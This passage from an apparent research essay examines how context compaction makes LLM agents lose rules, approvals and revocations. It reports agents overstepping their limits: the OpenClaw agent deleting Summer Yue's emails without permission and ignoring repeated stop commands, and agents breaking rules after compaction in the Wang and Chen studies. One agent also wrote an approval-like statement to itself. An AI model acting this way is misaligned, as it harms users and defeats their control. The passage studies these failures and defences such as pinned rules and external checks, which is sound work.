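|---|---|---|---|---|
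| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Some of these failures occur because Claude's context window is too small for the largest environment, so it loses some of what it has read. Most of the agents also stopped increasing their tool use once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens, so they left part of it unread. In other cases, the agents had the information but altered details or forgot instructions.

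*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models over contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and up to a million tokens. The overall score was on average 24.3% lower over the longer range, with declines from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. The test removed the middle of any text that was too long for a model, so part of this decline reflects missing information.

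In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separate the two causes more cleanly, though with older models. They padded multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the relevant part word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that position also matters, even at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a third model were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the context.

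Long contexts can also lead models to assert things they do not know. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of documents than with 32,000. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents did not mention. If answering counts as an action, each invented answer violates the know-before-acting requirement.

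### Four ways to shorten a context

Once space runs out, the agent program has to decide what the next call receives. Each common method corresponds to a memory map.

| Method | What the model receives | Memory map | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The latest n messages | Window of n − 1 | A setting in OpenAI's Assistants API |
| Selection | Some of the old entries, unchanged | Keeps or deletes each entry by a rule | OpenCode's removal of old tool outputs |
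| Summary | A new text in place of the history | Replaces the old state with the new text | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Retrieval | The recent context and records found by a search | Adds entries to a store outside the context | MemGPT |

Truncation gives a fixed window only if the program counts messages. If it counts tokens, one long tool result can push out fifty short messages. Another setting in the Assistants API removes messages from the middle, so early messages can remain in the context long after later ones are removed.

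With selection, an agent can learn from a missing entry. If a fixed rule keeps every failed test and deletes the passed ones, an agent that finds no failure in its context knows that no test it ran has failed. If the rule deleted all old test results, the agent would not know this.

A summary may leave out how many steps have passed, and then the agent's view is no longer synchronous. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so if two histories have led to the same summary, no later summary can distinguish them, although a new observation still can. Tirmazi and colleagues therefore regard a single compaction as the most favourable case for the agent. Compaction may lose a rule or an approval as well as a fact.

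Du describes retrieval-based memory with two functions. One updates the store, and the other uses the model's current input to select what the model receives. If the first function stores everything, the store has perfect recall, but the model still receives only what the second function selects.

### How short a summary can be

Tirmazi and colleagues ask how many bits a summary needs if the agent must answer later questions from the summary alone. They compare this with a problem from communication theory in which Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question about the data that Alice did not know in advance, and he must answer it from her message. The *one-way communication complexity* of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a given level.

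The theorem is that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length. The proof matches the two problems by treating Alice as the program that writes the summary and Bob as the model that later reads it. Any method for one problem therefore works for the other, with the same length and the same errors.

Suppose a project may use any of 20 software packages, and a user may later ask whether it uses a particular one. If the agent must always answer correctly from its summary, the summary must be different for each of the 2²⁰ possible sets of packages, because any two sets differ on at least one package. This requires at least 20 bits.

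A newly written summary can be shorter than a selection of old entries. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items and recording each one takes 10 bits. A list with one yes-or-no bit per item takes 1,024 bits and can represent any set of them. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a method that only keeps or deletes entries needs 10,240 bits to represent every set without errors, because it can identify the full set only by keeping all 1,024 entries.

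They also tested a real system by putting 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and having Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. The instructions stated that all later questions would ask whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list, and repeated the experiment with three random samples. The summaries contained about 14,000 bits.

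| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Summary by Opus 4.8, three samples | 50.5%, 53.5%, 55.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Bloom filter of the same size | about 32% |
| Theoretical minimum at this size | about 26% |
| Full list in the context | 2% |

A *Bloom filter* is an array of bits in which each item on the list marks several positions. An address is not on the list if any of its positions is unmarked, but if all are marked, other items may have marked them. An agent that can read the filter therefore sometimes knows that an address is not on the list but never knows that one is. Opus's summaries mainly described the kinds of address on the list, which didn't help the model tell whether a particular address was on it. In the run with the full list, the model still said that 4% of the listed addresses were not there.

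The comparison covers one service, one model and a task poorly suited to ordinary prose. It also takes the length of the summaries as given. For an arbitrary list, a filter that wrongly accepts only 1% of other addresses needs at least 100,000 bits, about seven times as many as the summaries had. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a language model could reliably decode such a filter from its context. Their theorem does not cover users who read the summary before choosing their question, or describe how errors grow over repeated compactions.

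### What sampling does to knowledge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the agent program usually draws one at random. Here too, a softmax function makes every probability greater than zero. Some programs exclude the least likely tokens, but without that step any text can follow any context, and the set of possible runs becomes enormous.

Knowledge from summaries is affected most. Suppose that at step 200 the model correctly writes in its summary that the payment tests passed. In another, extremely unlikely run, the tests failed but the model wrote the same summary. If the contexts are otherwise identical, the agent does not know that the tests passed, even in the run where the summary is correct. The agent does know this if fixed code copies the result from the test report into every shortened context.

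Because sampling could lead the model to request a release in any context, even one without a test result, no prompt can guarantee that every run meets the know-before-acting requirement. The agent program can guarantee this by carrying out a release only if the context contains a result from the test script, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions. For an act-when-known requirement, the program must take the action itself when the condition holds, because the model might never request it.

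An analyst can instead ignore runs below some probability or require only that φ be very likely given the context. Both standards fit sampled models better but are weaker than K.

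## What happens to rules, approvals and facts when a context is shortened

Suppose an agent tidies a user's inbox and may delete emails only with her approval, which she can later revoke. Let *approved* mean that she has approved the deletion and has not revoked her approval. The know-before-acting requirement is then G(delete → K approved).

### Four histories of an approval

At step 1 the user may send the agent a message approving the deletion of the emails, and at step 3 a message revoking that approval. If the emails are long, the context is full by step 5, and the agent program replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary's heading identifies it as a summary, and it may omit any message. In all four histories below, the agent deletes the emails at step 6.

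| History | Context at step 6 | Is *approved* true? | K approved, perfect recall | K approved, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never approved | Summary without an approval | no | no | no |
| Approved, context never shortened | Full conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| Approved, approval dropped | Summary without an approval | yes | yes | no |
| Approved and revoked, revocation dropped | Summary with the approval only | no | no | no |

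Knowledge is always true, so on either view the agent cannot know that the deletion is approved if the user never approved it or has revoked her approval. If her approval stands and the context hasn't been shortened, the context contains the whole conversation, and the agent knows on both views that the deletion is approved. The views disagree only when compaction drops an approval that is still in force. The full record then shows the approval, but the agent's summary is the same as it would be if the user had never approved the deletion.

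If an agent deletes a user's emails after her approval has dropped out of the context, the deletion meets the requirement on the perfect recall view but violates it on the context view. The same is true of releasing the payment module after its test result had left the context. The user may not mind, since she wanted the emails gone, but the agent could also have deleted them if she had never approved.

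A dropped revocation is more dangerous because the context still contains a correct record that the user once approved, and an agent that tries to follow the rule will take this as permission. The deletion violates the requirement on both views. Under perfect recall, the agent knew that the approval no longer stood, so an investigator who judges it by the log will conclude that it disobeyed. On the context view, the agent had no way of knowing that the approval had been revoked.

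### A summary with the word "approved"

In a fifth history, the user approves the deletion and never revokes her approval, the emails are long, and the summary keeps the approval. Everything in this summary is true and up to date. On the context view, the agent still doesn't know that the approval stands, because it would have the same summary if the user had revoked the approval and compaction had dropped the revocation.

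When a summary contains the word "approved", the agent knows that the approval is in force (K approved) only if it is in force in every run of the model in which the agent has that context. To establish this, the designer has to know what the program would have written after other histories, so checking one summary against its own history isn't enough.

If a summariser leaves out a revocation, the summary can show an approval that no longer stands. The summariser might also mistake a question such as "could these go?" for permission, or the agent may have written the approval itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Context Compaction* a session in which an agent wrote a statement that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. If a summariser copies such a statement, later contexts may not show who made it.

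The designer can avoid all this by having fixed code track the approval with a single bit. The user could approve and revoke with a button, and the code would copy the current status into each summary. The word "approved" would then appear in a summary only if the approval was in force when the summary was written, and any later revocation would be added to the context as a new message.

### Losing a fact and losing a rule

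An agent that has lost an approval but still has its rule can ask the user again. She has to answer the same question twice, but the agent deletes no email without her consent. Compaction can also drop the rule, and then the agent may see no reason to ask. The table is based on the assumption that an agent with the rule asks and an agent without it deletes.

| What compaction drops | Had the user approved? | Next action | Requirement, perfect recall | Requirement, context |
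|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval | yes | asks again | met | met |
| The rule and the approval | yes | deletes | met | violated |
| The rule | no | deletes | violated | violated |

A requirement still applies after the agent has lost the sentence that stated it, because the user still judges the agent by that requirement.

Losing the rule changes which contexts the model receives, and so what the agent does after a given history, even though the model would respond to any given context as before. The agent's policy, meaning its mapping from histories to actions, is therefore different and produces different runs. The results about transferring a requirement from one view to another don't apply, since they assume that the runs stay the same. If the agent deletes emails that the user never approved for deletion, the requirement is false on every view.

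### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had started deleting her emails without permission. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". She says this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process (quoted in Willison, 2026).

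Her screenshots show the agent running commands to clear out old emails while she asks what it is doing and then tells it three times to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to kill the processes on the computer that hosted it.

The screenshots support Yue's account of what the agent did but don't establish why. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the event as reported and attributes the explanation to Yue. She had doubts herself, and when somebody suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to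 her emails*, she called this "the part I haven't figured out yet".

I would put little weight on the agent's own reply, which seems to contradict her explanation. Yue later asked it whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its answer as "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If that is accurate, compaction did not permanently remove the instruction. But her question repeated the instruction, so an agent that had lost it could have given the same answer.

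The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. In the agent loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, a user's message enters the context only when the model has stopped requesting tools. If OpenClaw worked like this, her messages may have reached the model too late, in which case, on the context view, the agent didn't know she wanted it to stop. If they arrived in time, the agent ignored them, and a better memory would not have helped.

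According to Yue, she never approved the deletions, so they violated the know-before-acting requirement on every view, whatever caused them. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because protecting the instruction from compaction would have helped only if compaction caused the deletions.

### An experiment with a similar inbox

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this kind of failure under controlled conditions. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it once and then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion.

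No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. They did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 where it dropped the rule. This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the sessions continue only 20 different summaries, five of which kept the rule. Each summary was used with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue.

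Wang and colleagues then repeated the sessions, adding only a reminder of the rule to the first message after compaction. Agents still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Losing the rule therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem.

The experiment shows that compaction can cause the failure Yue described. It cannot show that compaction caused hers.

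### *Governance Decay*

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect with seven models and nine rules. Five rules were company policies, such as a ban on sending email outside the company or a $100 spending limit. The other four covered actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. In each episode, the agent received a rule, worked through a series of harmless tasks, and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect.

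No model broke the rule when it was in the full context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. The table shows the rates by model, alongside the rates for agents that had never received the rule.

| Model | Never given the rule | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
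| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

The study's 1,323 episodes are split across seven conditions, so the overall 30% comes from 189 episodes and each percentage for a single model from 27. In a larger run with five of the models, the increase was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43), so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between individual models are less certain.

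Compaction raised the violation rate most for company policies, by 50 points, compared with 6 points for rules that models often follow without being told. Training has put something like these rules into the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change, but the weights hold no similar copy of a policy that exists only in the context.

To test whether losing the rule caused the violations, Chen had a language model judge which summaries still contained it. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. This comparison covers five of the models and combines ordinary compaction with adversarial tests, in which outsiders tried to get the rule deleted. A keyword search of the summaries from all seven models gave similar violation rates, 1% and 43%.

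Summaries that keep the rule might also be better in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen tested this more directly in a smaller experiment with GLM-5.1. When he removed the rule from a summary, the agent broke it in 60% of cases, and when he put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero. The model also followed the rule in the unshortened context of 5,900 tokens, so the conversation's length did not cause the violations.

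### Who writes the summary

An agent program can use one model to write the summary and another to act on it. Chen tried all combinations of three models on the five company policies. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

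GLM broke the rule in 7% of episodes with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good record in the main experiment was largely due to the summaries it wrote. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranges from 33% to 93% depending on which model acts, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. Each pairing of agent and summariser has only 15 episodes, so 7% means a single violation.

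Replacing the summariser can make a previously safe agent break its rules, even though the same model makes the decisions. Testing the acting model with the rule in its context is therefore not enough.

### How much depends on the length of the summary

Chen deliberately used a tight word limit for the summaries. When he varied the limit, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% at 300 words to 23% at 15 words, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The headline figure of 30% therefore applies to aggressive compaction and is not a general rate for agents. But a long session may involve several compactions, and the rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

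Wang and colleagues used much longer conversations and ordinary compaction prompts, and also found heavy losses. Open models wrote summaries of about 300 to 900 tokens whether the conversation had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so in longer conversations the rules had to share the same space with more material. In conversations with many tool calls, the best of these models kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens but only 36% at 100,000.

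The researchers had inserted these rules themselves. They also tested 126 instructions that were already present in GitHub bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

An agent's test scores may not show these losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing earlier compaction hardly changed the scores of models with a context window of a million tokens. But in real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can get full marks on a task even after forgetting which files it was not supposed to touch.

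### Three responses

A designer can keep rules and approvals in a part of the context that compaction is not allowed to change, make the agent look them up again before it acts, or have a separate program check each action. These options differ in where the approval must be recorded and in how they affect what the model knows.

| Response | Where the approval must be recorded | Does the model know *approved* when it requests the deletion? | Can the agent still delete without approval? |
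|---|---|---|---|
| Protected context | In every context | Yes, if the record is complete and correct | Yes, if the model ignores the record |
| Re-reading the source | In a store the agent can open | Yes, if it has just read a current record | Yes, if the model doesn't look or ignores what it reads |
| External check | In a log or database the check can read | Not necessarily | No, if the check has the right rule and data |

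**Protected context.** Chen calls his version *constraint pinning*. The agent program stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought the violation rate back to zero for all seven models. The agents carried out 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in its original place in the context, so pinning did not make them refuse too much.

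Many agent programs already protect the system prompt. Compaction did not increase violations of rules that Chen placed there, but it raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message and by 45 points for rules loaded from the agent's memory. Yue's instruction was the kind of message that programs usually shorten.

Wang and colleagues use a small language model to decide which messages contain a rule worth protecting. The model reads every user message and adds lasting instructions to a register, which the program attaches to each summary. The register contained between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation. To test whether agents followed the rules, the researchers asked them to choose between two actions, one of which broke a rule. Agents chose correctly in about 54% of cases without the register, hardly better than guessing, and in 93% to 96% with it.

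Such a register needs more care when it tracks approvals. The one Wang and colleagues describe only gains entries. A register that added approvals but missed revocations would recreate the dangerous history in which the agent sees an outdated permission. If the register records every approval and revocation in order, the agent can tell from its context whether the approval stands, as well as it could under perfect recall. A language model compiling the register can miss or invent an entry, so the register makes the agent better informed on average but doesn't guarantee K approved.

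An agent that has lost an approval from its context can look for it in the original conversation or in a file. What the agent knows then depends on its context after it has read the record. If the user can revoke her approval after the agent reads the file but before it deletes the emails, the agent knows only that the approval stood when it read the file. The deletion tool can close this gap by checking the record itself and deleting in the same operation, but the tool is then acting as an external check.

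Re-reading works better for specifications than for rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* points out that compaction tends to keep what the agent could read again from disk anyway, while many of the users' instructions exist only in the conversation. The agent can re-read these only if the program saves the conversation where the agent can open it. Compaction can also drop the instruction to look before acting, since that is itself a rule. Yue's agent told her that it had written her rule into a memory file. The file protects her inbox only if the program puts it into every context or something reliably makes the agent open it.

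*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a program that checks every tool call before it takes effect. The developer writes the rules in a formal language. For example, a rule might let an agent open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C keeps its own log of all tool calls and their results, and can also query the current state of the tools' databases. It adds each proposed call to the log and tests whether the extended log would still satisfy the rules. If not, it blocks the call and has the model generate another one. The log is separate from the model's context, so compacting the context cannot remove anything from it.

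The researchers tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. *Conformance* measures how well the agents follow the rules, and *utility* is the share of tasks they complete without breaking a rule.

| Model | Conformance without the check | With it | Utility without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

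Agent-C refuses every call that would break a rule, so the 100% is expected. The rise in utility is more informative, because a strict check could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work. These tests did not examine compaction. In one case, Claude tried to send a refund to the wrong account even though its system prompt prohibited this, so protecting the rule from compaction would not have been enough.

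To use Agent-C for the inbox, the developer would have to turn "wait until I tell you to" into a formal rule. Agent-C's log contains tool calls but not ordinary chat messages, so a tool or database that the check can read would have to store each approval and revocation. If the rule were wrong or a revocation were missing, the check would consistently allow deletions it should block.

The check does not show the model beforehand whether the approval stands. If the approval is no longer in the model's context and the model requests the deletion anyway, the check may find the approval in its database and allow the deletion. The model and the check together then meet the know-before-acting requirement, but the model alone does not. The same is true of a policy guarded by a shield that stores more than the policy does. If the model knows how the check works, it can infer from a successful deletion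 that the approval stood.

For the inbox I would use both the check and a protected record. The check prevents deletions without approval even when the model ignores its instructions. The record shows the model whether it has permission, so it doesn't ask the user again or keep requesting deletions that the check will block.
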